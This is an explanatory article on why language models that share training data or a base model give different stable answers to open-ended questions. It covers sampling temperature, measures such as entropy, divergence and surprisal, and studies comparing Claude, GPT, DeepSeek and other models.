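# Why language models that share pretraining data develop different stable preferences

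## What a language model's preference is, and what related models share

In *Marcus, Marcus, Marcus!*, Smith asked Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.5 for a randomly selected male name 100 times, and it answered "Marcus" every time. Each request was fresh, and the answers were sampled with the usual randomness.

A large language model is a program that computes how likely each possible continuation of a text is. Developers build chat assistants such as Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini from these models. People often ask these assistants for things with many acceptable answers, such as a name for a character, a cheese, or a number between 1 and 100. An assistant tends to give the same few answers repeatedly, and a closely related model may give different ones just as consistently. The difference could come from the text the models learn from, the later training that turns them into assistants,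 copying from other models, or chance. Telling these causes apart requires being clear about what a preference is and what makes two models related.

### From scores to answers

A model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. It computes a score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities, and the software draws a token at random in proportion to them. Temperature comes in just before the softmax step, as University of New Mexico's *The temperature parameter* (2026) explains: the software divides every score by the temperature $T$. A token with score $z_i$ therefore gets the probability

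$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

At $T = 1$ the scores stay the same. A lower temperature widens the gaps between them, which makes the highest-scoring token more likely, and a higher temperature narrows the gaps. Division by zero is undefined, so at $T = 0$ the software always picks the highest-scoring token, which is called greedy decoding.

Only the gaps matter. Take a question with two possible answers whose scores differ by 5. The favourite's probability is $1/(1 + e^{-5/T})$, and from that follows the chance that a hundred separate draws all give the same favourite:

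| Temperature | Favourite's probability | Chance of 100 favourites in 100 draws |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 99.9% | 92% |
| 1 | 99.3% | 51% |
| 2 | 92.4% | 0.04% |

Random sampling need not produce variety. At temperature 1, the less likely option has less than a 1% chance of being chosen, and even at temperature 2, the model chooses the more likely option over 90% of the time.

Real questions have more than two possible answers, which makes it harder to get the same one every time. If a hundred alternatives each trail the top answer by 5, the top answer's share at temperature 1 is only about 60%. Raising its share to 99.3% requires a lead of about 9.6 over each alternative, and even then, a temperature of 2 would cut the share to 55%. A hundred identical names in a row at an ordinary temperature are therefore a sign of a very large lead.

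A service may not apply the temperature a researcher requests. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models the same one-word questions, then repeated them with the temperature set to 0. The spread of answers did not change on 47 of the 105 connections, including those to every Claude model and every GPT model from GPT-5 on.

### What counts as a preference

A preference, in the behavioural sense, is a stable tendency to give or choose one answer when several would be acceptable. The term does not imply feeling or wanting; a loaded die has a preference for six in the same sense. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (Blumer, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) contrasts "When was Netflix founded?", which has a right answer, with "What should I name my child?", and studies choices where no option clearly wins. One reply is not enough to reveal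 a preference, so researchers ask the same question many times in fresh conversations to estimate the preference distribution, which is the set of probabilities of all the possible answers. The most frequent answer is called the modal answer.

How a question is put can change the result, and four ways of asking are easy to confuse.

The question "What is your favourite colour?" asks for a favourite, so a consistent respondent should give the same reply every time. Some researchers explicitly tell models not to answer at random. A prompt in *Value Leakage* (2026) that asks models to rate activities includes the words "Give your own preference for the activity. Do not randomize."

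A model asked to name a random colour should vary its answer, so a fixed reply is a fault. If asked for a random number between 1 and 100, it should give each number about 1% of the time. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, found that Qwen3-Max, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, answered 42 in all thirty draws at temperature 1. The main model in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) gave 42 in 78% of 200 requests, and 7 in 97% when the range was 1 to 10. When the researchers forbade 42, the model gave 37 in 52% of its answers.

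"Name a colour" is a bare choice. The request doesn't mention taste or chance, so a model that always gives the same answer breaks no instruction. All 96 questions in Parikh's census are of this type, and the models answered "oak" to "Name a tree" 95% of the time. The answer also depends on the verb. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (Parikh, 2026), a companion study of brands, asked 102 models to name a running shoe brand and mostly got Nike, but when it asked them to recommend one, it mostly got Brooks. A model gave its most frequent answer 89% of the time when asked only to name a brand, but picked that same brand only 31% of the time when asked to recommend brands and then pick one of them. The verb matters outside brands too, as models that name ketchup when asked to name a sauce will choose pesto when asked to choose one.

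Choosing between tasks is different too, because the prompt supplies the options and the model doesn't have to recall any. In *Value Leakage*, models score one activity at a time from 0 to 100. Anthropic tests task preferences as part of its assessment of model welfare, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. When the prompt supplies the options, their order can bias the choice. Parikh showed every list of brands in both orders because models that have only been pretrained favour whichever brand comes first.

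A result from one of these formats may not hold in another. For example, a model that always gives 42 when asked for a random number may give a different number when asked for its favourite, so Bruckner treats the two requests as separate tests.

### The stages of training

Training begins with pretraining. The developer starts with random weights, the numbers that determine the model's scores, and adjusts them over a huge collection of text so that the model predicts each next token better. Anthropic lists the training data for its Fable and Mythos models as publicly available information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data that other models generated. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Parikh therefore had to test which browser a base model leans towards by giving it the opening of a sentence, "If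 you want a good web browser, I recommend", and looking at what came next.

Post-training is all the training that comes after the base model. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to answer prompts by imitating written answers to example prompts.

In preference optimisation, a person or another model marks one of two answers to a prompt as better, and training makes that answer more probable relative to the other. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a common method that trains the model directly on such pairs.

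In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a reward function scores them, and training raises the probability of the answers that scored well. The score may come from a test with a definite result, such as whether a program runs, or from another model's rating.

In character training, the developer uses methods like those above to give the assistant particular traits, values or a manner. The term refers more to this aim than to a particular technique. Anthropic, for instance, writes that post-training should produce an assistant that behaves in line with the values in Claude's constitution, the company's published account of how Claude should act.

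Developers vary and repeat these steps, and outsiders can rarely watch. One exception is the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, which has released checkpoints (fixed copies of the weights) from each training stage of OLMo 3 7B, OLMo 3.1 32B and Tülu 3 8B. Anyone can ask the base model and the SFT, DPO and reinforcement-learning versions the same question and see where the answer changes.

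### Four kinds of kinship

Models that people call related because they carry the same developer's brand name may have a great deal in common or very little. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, and Anthropic sells them under two names because their safeguards differ. The name Gemma 4 covers at least five models of different sizes, according to Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026). Models sold under different brands may also be the same model. The company Writer markets Palmyra X5 as its own, but Bruckner found its answers as close to those of an open Qwen model as two samples from a single model typically are to each other. Bruckner presents this as a statistical finding and makes no accusation.

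Models can also share pretraining data without sharing any weights. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) names Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that any developer can download. A new model may also learn partly from the output of older related models. OpenAI made some of Astra's training data with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, and Google used its Gemini 3 models in the same way for Gemma 4. Outsiders cannot work out how much data any two closed models share. OpenAI, for example, gives the quantity of text only as "more than 10 trillion tokens".

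Sharing a base model ties two models much more closely, because both start post-training from the same weights. V3-0324 and V3.2, two releases by the Chinese company DeepSeek, are among the best-documented examples. According to the company's release notes, as Parikh reports them, both derive from one base model, V3. DeepSeek only redid the post-training for V3-0324. For V3.2, it trained the existing weights further and changed the reinforcement-learning recipe, but did not pretrain a new model. Methods for detecting whether one model derives from another rely on similarities between them. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) starts from the observation that fine-tuning usually changes a model only a little, and checks whether a suspected descendant's outputs match those of its supposed parent more often than those of unrelated models.

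Models that share a base can lose this likeness, though. Nvidia built one of its Nemotron models on Meta's Llama 3.3, but Bruckner found its one-word answers closer to those of Qwen models than to those of any Llama. Bruckner's explanation is that heavy post-training overwrote what the model inherited from Llama. The similarity of two models' answers is therefore only weak evidence of whether they share a base.

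Apart from identical copies, the most closely related models differ only in their random seed, the number that initializes a computer's random number generator. A developer could post-train one base model twice on the same data and change only the seed. The published comparisons change the seed from the start of pretraining, which produces separate base models trained by the same recipe. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) compares such models from Pythia, a set of open research models. The seed determined their initial weights and the order in which they saw the training text. Two of the nine new seeds produced models that differed considerably from the rest, and both models had sudden jumps in error during training.

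Models that differ only in their random seed also diverge. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured how far apart such models' next-token probabilities were during training. The models' predictions first converged sharply, then diverged sharply. The larger models then slowly converged again, but the smaller ones never did. Agreement came sooner and more reliably on frequent tokens and function words, such as "the" and "of", than on rare tokens and content words. A favorite cheese or man's name is a content word, so one-word preferences may be especially sensitive to the random seed. But this is an inference from results on running text, and Fehlauer and colleagues did not ask their models to choose anything.

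### What developers disclose

For most commercial models nobody outside the company knows which of these ties applies. Developers seldom disclose which closed models share a base.

European law requires all providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The template for these summaries (European Commission, 2025) has an entry for "model dependencies", but it covers only modifications of models already on the Union market. A company that builds three products on one unreleased base therefore doesn't have to mention the base.

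The entries therefore give little detail. In Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the entry is "Not applicable". OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as "not a modification or a fine-tune of a prior model", and uses the same sentence in its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) and *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026). If "prior model" means a released one, as the template suggests, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 could still share an unreleased base, or they could equally share only the company's data and methods.

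Google discloses more about how its models are related. Gemini 3.5 Flash was developed from Gemini 3 Flash, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026), and Gemini 3.1 Pro was developed from Gemini 3 Pro, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026). Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) describes Gemini 3 Pro as not a modification of an earlier model. These statements don't specify how much or what kind of further training separates each model from its parent.

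Even less information is available about the models in the "Marcus" experiment. In *GPAI Training Transparency*, the research group AIAL, which tracks the European summaries, reports finding 80. It found none for another 46 models, although on its preliminary reading the law requires one for each. All five Claude models that Smith tested (Opus 4.5 and 4.6, Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, and Haiku 4.5) are among the 46. AIAL's *Claude Opus 4.5* classifies the "Marcus" model as new rather than fine-tuned, but without a summary from Anthropic, that label doesn't establish what Opus 4.5 shares with related models.

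Technical tests do not fill the gap for closed models. *Stemma* (2026) describes a way to test whether one model derives from another. It works on a suspect model that returns only text, but it needs the source model's next-token scores, and an outsider comparing two closed products doesn't have those scores for either one.

A difference between two models with the same brand name therefore does not show that post-training caused it. Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 may have separate base models, which may differ in size and training text, and even an identical recipe run with another seed could have changed some answers. Attributing a difference to post-training requires either a documented common base, as with the two DeepSeek models, or checkpoints from before and after the stage in question.

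## How to measure a preference distribution

A comparison between two releases, or checkpoints from before and after a training stage, can be no more reliable than the measurement of each model's answers. Parikh's census and Bruckner's study of one-word answers both repeat each question and count the replies, and they supply much of the evidence on one-word preferences.

### Asking and counting

Every request starts a new conversation. If an earlier answer such as "oak" is still in the conversation, the model may repeat it or deliberately choose another, and either would distort the count. The wording also stays fixed, because even small changes can shift the answers. When Parikh asked models to name a gemstone, 30% of the answers were diamond, compared with 88% when the request was for "a precious stone".

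The researcher then sends the same request many times. Identical replies are informative only if the model generated each one separately, and a service could store a reply and send it again. Bruckner checked for this by timing the replies, since a stored one would arrive almost instantly. In 2,040 cases, a model gave the same answer to a question every time, and none of these cases had the timing of a stored reply.

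The next step is normalisation, which counts different forms of an answer as the same item. Parikh's program puts replies in lower case, removes punctuation and keeps the last word, so "A common color is blue." becomes "blue". It also merges plurals with singulars, and "t-rex" with "tyrannosaurus". Bruckner keeps the first word instead, converts Chinese and Arabic numerals to Latin digits, and sets aside refusals, empty replies and replies that don't fit the question. About 97.6% of replies were usable overall, but only 61% of those from one model that often answered in full sentences. Dividing each answer's count by the number of usable replies gives the estimated preference distribution.

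### The census and the fingerprint

Both studies queried models through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to models from many companies. Parikh wanted to know how often different models choose the same answer, which requires many questions. Bruckner wanted a cheap way to check whether a company is serving the model it advertises. That requires a detailed record of each model's answers to a few questions, which Bruckner calls a fingerprint.

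| | Parikh | Bruckner |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 105 | 165 |
| Questions | 96, nearly all of the form "Name a tree" | 10, including random numbers, favourite colours and a coin flip |
| Languages | English | English, Russian, Chinese, Arabic |
| Runs per question | 8 | 30, or 15 for expensive models |
| Replies collected | 78,708 | 326,047 |
| Requested temperature | 1, with a second round at 0 | 1, plus 3 runs at 0 |
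| Step-by-step reasoning | Left at the service's default | Switched off |
| Main measure | Surprisal against all other models | Jensen–Shannon divergence between two models |

The census covers far more subjects, but eight runs give only a rough estimate of any one distribution. The fingerprint has 40 cells, each covering one question in one language, and the 30 runs per cell show a model's second and third choices much more clearly. Bruckner left out more than half of OpenRouter's catalogue, including specialised models, duplicates and models whose reasoning cannot be switched off. The whole collection cost $34.44.

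### Entropy and divergence

Suppose we ask two models 30 times each for a random number between 1 and 100. Model A answers 42 in 27 runs and 37 in the other 3. Model B answers 47 in 24 runs and 42 in the other 6.

Entropy measures how spread out each model's answers are. If $p_i$ is the share of answer $i$, the entropy in bits is

$$H(P) = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

The entropy is 0.47 bits for model A, with shares of 0.9 and 0.1, and 0.72 bits for model B, with shares of 0.8 and 0.2. Two equally likely answers would give 1 bit, and a fair draw from 1 to 100 would give 6.64 bits. The median cell in Bruckner's study has an entropy of 1.00 bit, so both imaginary models are somewhat more repetitive than typical.

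Entropy doesn't depend on which answers a model gives. A model that always says 42 and a model that always says 47 both score zero, although they never agree. Comparing two models takes the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which uses the average of their distributions, $M = (P+Q)/2$:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q) = H(M) - \frac{H(P) + H(Q)}{2}$$

Pooling the answers of A and B in equal parts gives 42 a share of 0.55, 47 a share of 0.40 and 37 a share of 0.05. The entropy of this mixture is 1.22 bits. Subtracting 0.60, the average of the two separate entropies, leaves a divergence of about 0.62. The divergence would be 0 if the models had identical distributions, since pooling would add no spread, and 1 if they had no answer in common.

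Divergence has limitations too. It treats 42 and 43 as no more alike than 42 and 7. It also combines differences in favourite and differences in spread into a single number. A model that always says 42 is 0.31 bits away from one that says 42 half the time and other numbers the rest of the time, even though 42 may be the favourite of both.

Two samples from one model rarely match exactly, so a divergence needs a noise floor for comparison. Bruckner separates each model's odd-numbered runs from its even-numbered ones and computes the divergence between the halves. For model A, the halves are 0.01 apart if the three 37s split two and one, and 0.11 apart if all three land in one half. Both distances are far below the 0.62 between A and B. Across Bruckner's real models, the median distance in a single cell was 0.075 between halves of one model's runs and 0.489 between halves from different models.

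### What thirty runs leave open

Thirty runs are plenty to establish that model A's favourite is 42, but they are much less reliable for rare answers, and this affects the entropy estimate. If a model gives one alternative answer 3% of the time, its true entropy is 0.19 bits. But the alternative never appears in 40% of 30-run samples, and the estimate is then zero.

Small samples therefore make models look more repetitive than they are, on average. With $K$ possible answers and $N$ runs, the entropy estimate is too low by roughly $(K-1)/(2N \ln 2)$ bits, as long as $N$ is large compared with $K$. For ten possible answers, that is about 0.2 bits at 30 runs and 0.4 at 15. The expensive models in Bruckner's study had 15 runs each, so this bias alone will make them seem slightly more fixed than the others. Thirty runs can also contain at most 30 different answers, so the estimate cannot exceed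 4.9 bits, even for a perfect random number generator with a true entropy of 6.64 bits.

A perfect record leaves doubt as well. If a model gives some other answer with probability $p$, the chance of $n$ identical favourites in a row is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the largest $p$ that the record still allows at the usual 95% confidence level:

| Identical answers in a row | Chance of another answer that remains possible |
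|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 15 | 18% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |

Smith's hundred "Marcus" replies are still compatible with about a 3% chance of a different name. Eight identical answers in the census are compatible with a model that gives a different answer almost a third of the time. The census averages over 96 questions, so its overall scores are much more reliable than its result for any one model and question.

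Some researchers avoid repeated draws by asking the model to state its probabilities. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) gave nine open models a list of 300 American airports and asked how likely a traveller was to choose each. They repeated the request up to 20 times. The top of the list settled quickly, with the same five most likely destinations in 36 of 74 pairs of replies, but the rare destinations kept changing. For flights from Indianapolis, one reply from a Llama model with 70 billion weights named 19 destinations, while 20 replies together named 32.

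When asked for its distribution, a model may describe one and answer according to another. The model that gave 42 for 78% of its random numbers was tested in a study of this mismatch. Huang and colleagues acknowledge an argument that reading a model's internal probabilities is more faithful than asking about them, but reply that they are testing whether the stated distributions are reproducible, which doesn't require them to be accurate. If the weights are open, a researcher can read the probabilities directly and avoid sampling error. For closed models, counting sampled answers is usually the only option.

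### Surprisal against the field

Divergence compares two models at a time. Parikh's answer-choice surprisal instead measures how unusual a model's answers are among those of all the other models, which Parikh calls the field. For model $m$ and answer $a$ to one question, it is

$$s(a) = -\log_2 \frac{n_{-m}(a) + 1}{N_{-m} + V}$$

Here $n_{-m}(a)$ is the number of times the other models gave that answer, $N_{-m}$ is the total number of their answers, and $V$ is the number of distinct answers across all the models, including $m$. The counts leave out model $m$'s own answers so that an answer doesn't look common just because model $m$ repeats it. Adding one to every count (add-one smoothing) keeps the score large but finite for an answer that no other model gave. A model's overall score is the average over all its answers to all the questions.

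If the other 104 models have given 832 answers to "Name a tree", 790 of them "oak", and ten different trees occur in all, then "oak" scores 0.09 bits. "Maple" scores 5.3 bits if it occurs 20 times, and a tree that no other model has named scores 9.7 bits. An answer that scores one bit higher than another is half as common.

A model's surprisal score depends on which models it is compared with. The score could be misleadingly low for a model with many relatives in the comparison, since they may give similar answers. Parikh tested this by rescoring every model without its relatives, and the ranking barely changed, with a correlation of 0.993 between the two versions. Surprisal also doesn't measure whether two unusual models resemble each other, because both can score 3 bits without sharing any answers.

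### An unusual favourite or a wide spread

A high surprisal score can arise in two ways. In the tree example, a model that answers "maple" in all eight runs scores 5.3 bits, while a model that answers "oak" four times and then names four trees that no other model named scores 4.9. The scores are close, but only the maple model has an unusual preference. The other model has the usual favourite but often gives different answers.

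Parikh separates these cases with mode surprisal, which scores only the most frequent answer to each question. The maple model stays at 5.3 bits and the straying model drops to about 0.1. Among the real models, WizardLM-2 falls from 3.04 bits to 1.95 under this measure. Claude Fable 5 hardly changes, moving from 1.76 to 1.81, so its unusual answers are the ones it gives most often.

Mode surprisal only partly removes the effect of spread. WizardLM-2 gives about four different answers in eight runs on average, and the most frequent of them may have come up only two or three times, so another eight runs could easily produce a different most frequent answer. A greedy re-run, at temperature 0, handles this better because it involves no random draw. WizardLM-2's score then falls to 0.94 bits, the lowest of any model in that round.

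### When the service ignores the temperature

A greedy re-run works only if the service applies the setting, and 47 of the census's 105 connections apparently did not. Part of the reason is that some models accept only the default temperature. According to Anthropic's migration guide, any other value produces an error on Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 5. A user in the OpenAI forum thread *GPT-5 models* quotes a similar error message, which says that the model supports only the default value of 1.

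Researchers who use OpenRouter may never see such an error. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide*, the service silently ignores the temperature setting for Opus 4.7, and the request still succeeds. Researchers can therefore unknowingly report "temperature 0" for answers that the model sampled at its default temperature.

The figure of 47 may be too high. Parikh counted a connection as obeying the request if the number of different answers, divided by the number of runs, fell by at least 0.05 over four runs. Claude Opus 4.6 gives only about 1.2 different answers in eight runs at the ordinary setting. Over four runs, its ratio can hardly be above 0.30, and it cannot fall below 0.25 because there is always at least one answer. Even perfect obedience could therefore hardly lower the ratio by more than the required 0.05. Opus 4.6 is among the 47, although OpenRouter lists temperature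 as a supported setting for it. For a model this repetitive, the test cannot distinguish a service that ignores the temperature from one that applies it.

Two models may be sampled at different temperatures even when the requests specify the same one, because one service may apply the setting while the other does not. A difference in the models' favourite answers is still fairly reliable, since temperature doesn't change which answer is most likely when the answer is a single token, but a difference in entropy is less reliable because it may come from the temperature.

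### When one word is too few

Asking for a one-word reply makes the answers easy to count, but it can also affect the choice. Parikh repeated all the questions without the one-word limit and counted the first answer the model settled on in each reply. This made little difference for everyday things. "Oak" made up 94% of the answers with the limit and 95% without it, and "apple" made up 83% and 84%.

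Results differed for names of people. When asked to name a painter in one word, the models answered Picasso 59% of the time, but without the limit their most common answer was Vincent van Gogh. People usually call Picasso by one word and van Gogh by at least two, so the limit favours Picasso for a reason unrelated to painting.

The one-word limit also affects comparisons between models more than it affects the overall favourites. Models that scored as unusual under the limit tended to be unusual without it, but the correlation between the two rankings was only 0.58. A small difference between two models' census scores may therefore not carry over to ordinary replies.

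### Making the model choose between two options

Counting replies doesn't work when a question is so broad that almost every reply would be different, such as what state of the world a model would prefer. For these questions, researchers give the model two options at a time and require it to choose one. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin et al., 2025) used 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot". These make 124,750 possible pairs, so a program selected the most informative ones, and the model usually answered each prompt ten times.

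The researchers then looked for a set of numbers, called utilities, that would reproduce the choices. In the Thurstonian model that they used, the utility of each outcome varies from one choice to the next around an average $\mu$ with variance $\sigma^2$. The probability of choosing $x$ over $y$ is

$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose $x$ 84% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model, a common alternative, gives each option a single score $\theta$ and sets the probability to $1/(1+e^{-(\theta_x-\theta_y)})$. This is the same formula as the softmax for two answers at temperature 1.

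A program can fit utilities to almost any set of choices, so the fit needs testing on pairs it did not use. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) requires the fitted utilities to correctly predict at least 85% of the choices on those pairs, and all 28 of its fits passed.

The main weakness of the method is bias from the order of the options. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) measured this bias in 20 models that had to choose one of two tasks and then start on it. The paper added a term $\alpha$ to the Bradley–Terry formula to represent the advantage of coming first. The bias was largest when Llama 3.3 70B chose between occupational tasks, where the fitted odds were 257 to 1 in favour of the first of two equally attractive tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaned towards the second option when it chose between questions to answer, but towards the first when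 it chose between occupational tasks. A correction fitted to one set of options can therefore increase the bias on another.

The usual remedy is to ask about every pair in both orders and pool the answers. *Incoherent Values?* (2026), for example, puts each comparison to the model ten times in each order. A model that always picks option A then ends up with an even split between the two outcomes.

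An even split is the right reading if the model always picks A because it is indifferent. Mazeika and colleagues argue that models express indifference this way when the prompt allows no ties. GPT-4o chose whichever option came first when offered $3,000 or a car, but in both orders it chose $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000. Pooling the two orders also made the fitted utilities better at predicting new choices. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that position bias is concentrated where two options have nearly equal utility, which supports this interpretation.

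Indifference is a less convincing explanation for the largest order biases. On Wang and colleagues' scale, Llama 3.3 70B's bias is worth 964 points, while a model's most and least preferred types of question are typically just over 600 points apart. These figures come from different sets of options, but a bias that large would override most real differences in preference as well as settle near-ties. Pooling would still give an estimate, but it would rest on the few choices that order did not decide.

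Another problem remains after correction for order. A single set of utilities assumes that the model has one ranking, with some noise. If it chooses $x$ over $y$ and $y$ over $z$, each at least half the time, it should choose $x$ over $z$ at least as often as the larger of those two rates:

$$p_{xz} \ge \max(p_{xy}, p_{yz})$$

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested this on seven open models. They asked about every pair among 50 items in both orders, with four wordings and random labels in place of A and B. The models broke the rule more than noise around one ranking could explain, even when the researchers compared only choices made with the same wording and order. Asked whom a runaway car should hit, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B chose to hit a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman,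 but strongly preferred hitting the old woman over the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues explain this by suggesting that a model may switch between several consistent rankings, which a fitted utility averages. Preference cycles are rarer in Mazeika and colleagues' results, at less than 1% of the sampled triples for the largest models. The two results are compatible, because a model can break the rule above without producing a full cycle, and because Chawla and colleagues tested no model with more than 35 billion weights. They also found that some pairs of models with similar average rankings disagreed when their separate rankings were compared, so close agreement between two fitted utilities does not establish that the models choose alike.

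## Evidence that related models settle on different answers

### Names from five Claude models

The hundred "Marcus" replies were part of a larger experiment. In early 2026, Smith ran about 37,500 trials on five Claude models and published the results in a newsletter. Half the trials asked for a man's name and half for a woman's. Smith also varied the wording and sometimes put random text before the request, giving 360 combinations of model and prompt with roughly 100 trials each.

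Opus 4.5 gave "Marcus" every time when the prompt was plain, but the other models favoured different names. When asked for a woman's name, Haiku 4.5 chose Sophie 19% of the time, and Opus 4.6 chose Lorraine 14.7% of the time. Sonnet 4.5's two favourites, Marcus and Amara, made up 37% of its answers for both sexes combined.

The models also differed in how many names they used. Sonnet 4.5 produced only 214 different names in 7,500 trials. Its entropy was 4.47 bits, the same as picking at random from 22 equally likely names. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each had about 6.3 bits, equivalent to about 79 names. These figures pool every version of the prompt, so they overstate how much a model varies when the question stays the same. Pooling men's and women's names adds about one bit on its own, because the two lists hardly overlap.

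Smith concludes that the favourites are "more like a personality quirk" than a bias from a common training signal. The results only partly support this. "Marcus" came up 4,367 times, but each model received only about 3,700 requests for a man's name, so at least 600 of those answers came from models other than Opus 4.5. "Marcus" was also Sonnet 4.5's most common man's name under the plain wording. At least two of the five models therefore share a favourite and differ partly in how consistently they give it.

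### Fingerprints and families

Five models from one company are a small sample. Bruckner's fingerprints cover 165 models from many companies, and most of them are repetitive too. In the median cell, the most common answer makes up 71% of the replies.

The most common answer differs between models. When prompted in English for a random number between 1 and 100, Claude Sonnet 5 mostly gives 47 and Llama 3.3 mostly gives 53. GPT-4o varies between 42, 37 and 57, and Qwen3-Max always gives 42. Such differences between models are far larger than the sampling noise between two halves of one model's answers.

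Bruckner then tested whether relatives resemble each other. For each model, a program found the other model with the closest fingerprint and checked whether it belonged to the same family. It did in 59.5% of cases, compared with 18.4% by chance. The rate varied a great deal between families, as these counts, worked out from Bruckner's percentages, show:

| Family | Models | Closest model is in the same family |
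|---|---|---|
| GPT | 21 | 19 |
| GLM | 12 | 10 |
| Mistral | 16 | 13 |
| DeepSeek | 8 | 6 |
| Qwen | 30 | 22 |
| Claude | 12 | 7 |
| Llama | 12 | 7 |
| Gemini | 11 | 6 |

Five of the twelve Claude models answered more like some other company's model than like any other Claude. When Bruckner divided all the models into 19 groups by distance alone, the groups hardly matched the real families, scoring 0.023 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. The score was low partly because one of the 19 family labels, "other", covered 17 unrelated models. But the result also suggests that a model tends to resemble one or two close relatives rather than its whole family.

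Two models with documented ancestors differ in whether they stayed closest to their ancestor's family. Deep Cogito trained Cogito v2.1 from DeepSeek's V3 base, and its three closest neighbours are all DeepSeek models, at distances of 0.268 to 0.308. Nvidia's Nemotron, however, ended up closer to Qwen models (0.303) than to its Llama relatives.

Cogito's answers still differ considerably from those of its relatives. On the same scale, which averages over all the questions and languages, two halves of one model's answers typically differ by 0.140, and the answers of two unrelated models by 0.463. Some of Cogito's distance from its relatives may come from the companies that host the models, since the same model's answers typically differ by 0.227 between two hosts. Models that share a base can therefore give recognisably similar answers, but they don't always, and even those that do may have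 many different favourites.

### Siblings that disagree

Parikh's census includes pairs of models that one company released in the same generation, such as Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Fable 5 named gouda as its cheese and mango as its fruit in all eight runs, while the most common answers among all models were cheddar and apple. Over the 96 questions, 41% of Fable 5's answers differed from the most common answer, compared with 26% of Sonnet 5's. Their surprisal scores were 1.76 and 1.19 bits, respectively. When Parikh randomly shuffled the two models' answers, fewer than one in a thousand shuffles produced a gap that large.

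Fable 5 and Sonnet 5 have different favourite answers, and the gap isn't due to Fable 5 varying its answers more. On average, Fable 5 gave about 1.6 different answers in eight runs, and Sonnet 5 gave about 1.4. When Parikh scored only each model's most frequent answers, the gap grew from 0.57 to 0.73 bits.

OpenAI released three versions of GPT-5.6 on the same day, and they also differ. Luna scored 1.60 bits, Sol 1.94 and Terra 1.99. Terra named mango, an unusual favourite, in all eight runs, as did Fable 5, which comes from a rival company.

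Neither pattern shows that one type of model is always more unusual. Among the later Claude models, Sonnet 5.5 scored higher than Fable 5.1. Parikh calls the two sets of siblings exceptions that the census "detects and does not explain". It is also unknown whether the siblings in either set share a base model, so the cause could be pretraining or anything after it.

### Two DeepSeek models from one base

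Comparing DeepSeek's V3-0324 and V3.2 is more informative because both descend from the V3 base. Their most frequent answers still differ on 40 of the 96 questions.

| | V3-0324 | V3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with eight identical answers | 35 | 7 |
| Different answers in eight runs, on average | 2.1 | 3.6 |
| Surprisal in the ordinary runs | 1.61 bits | 3.23 bits |
| Surprisal at temperature 0 | 1.48 bits | 2.03 bits |

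V3.2 is the third most unusual model in the census, and its answers include Esperanto and Swahili for a language and the Charleston for a dance. Most of this comes from how widely its answers vary between runs. The gap between the two models is 1.62 bits in the ordinary runs but 0.55 at temperature 0, so about two thirds of it disappears without random sampling. The remaining third exists because V3.2's top answers are themselves less common among other models.

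Some of the 40 changed favourites are probably accidents of sampling, because V3.2 spreads its answers widely. If a model gives one answer 40% of the time, a second 30% of the time, and scatters the rest, the second answer will come up more often than the true favourite in 29% of eight-run samples. The gap in surprisal doesn't give the true number of changes either, because a model can switch from one common answer to another without changing its score.

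Differences between hosting companies are unlikely to explain the contrast. In an earlier version of the census, Parikh repeated some of the questions with both models on the same host, and the contrast remained.

Parikh attributes the gap to training after the base, which is correct for the original V3 base, but that training included more than post-training. V3.2 descends from V3 through V3.1, for which DeepSeek trained the V3 base on 839 billion more tokens, with additional long documents, before any post-training began. The comparison therefore shows that two models can start from the same weights and end up with different favourites, but it can't isolate the effect of post-training.

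### What nearly all models agree on

The same census also found a great deal of agreement. When asked to name a tool, the models said "hammer" 95% of the time, and they said "oak" just as often when asked to name a tree. In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer made up at least 80% of replies. Even the prompt "Pick a word", which allows any English word, produced "serendipity" in 46% of replies.

Agreement was weaker in other categories. The most common answer had a 58% share in the median category and a 23% share for virtues, where it was honesty. Related models can differ more on such questions than on trees.

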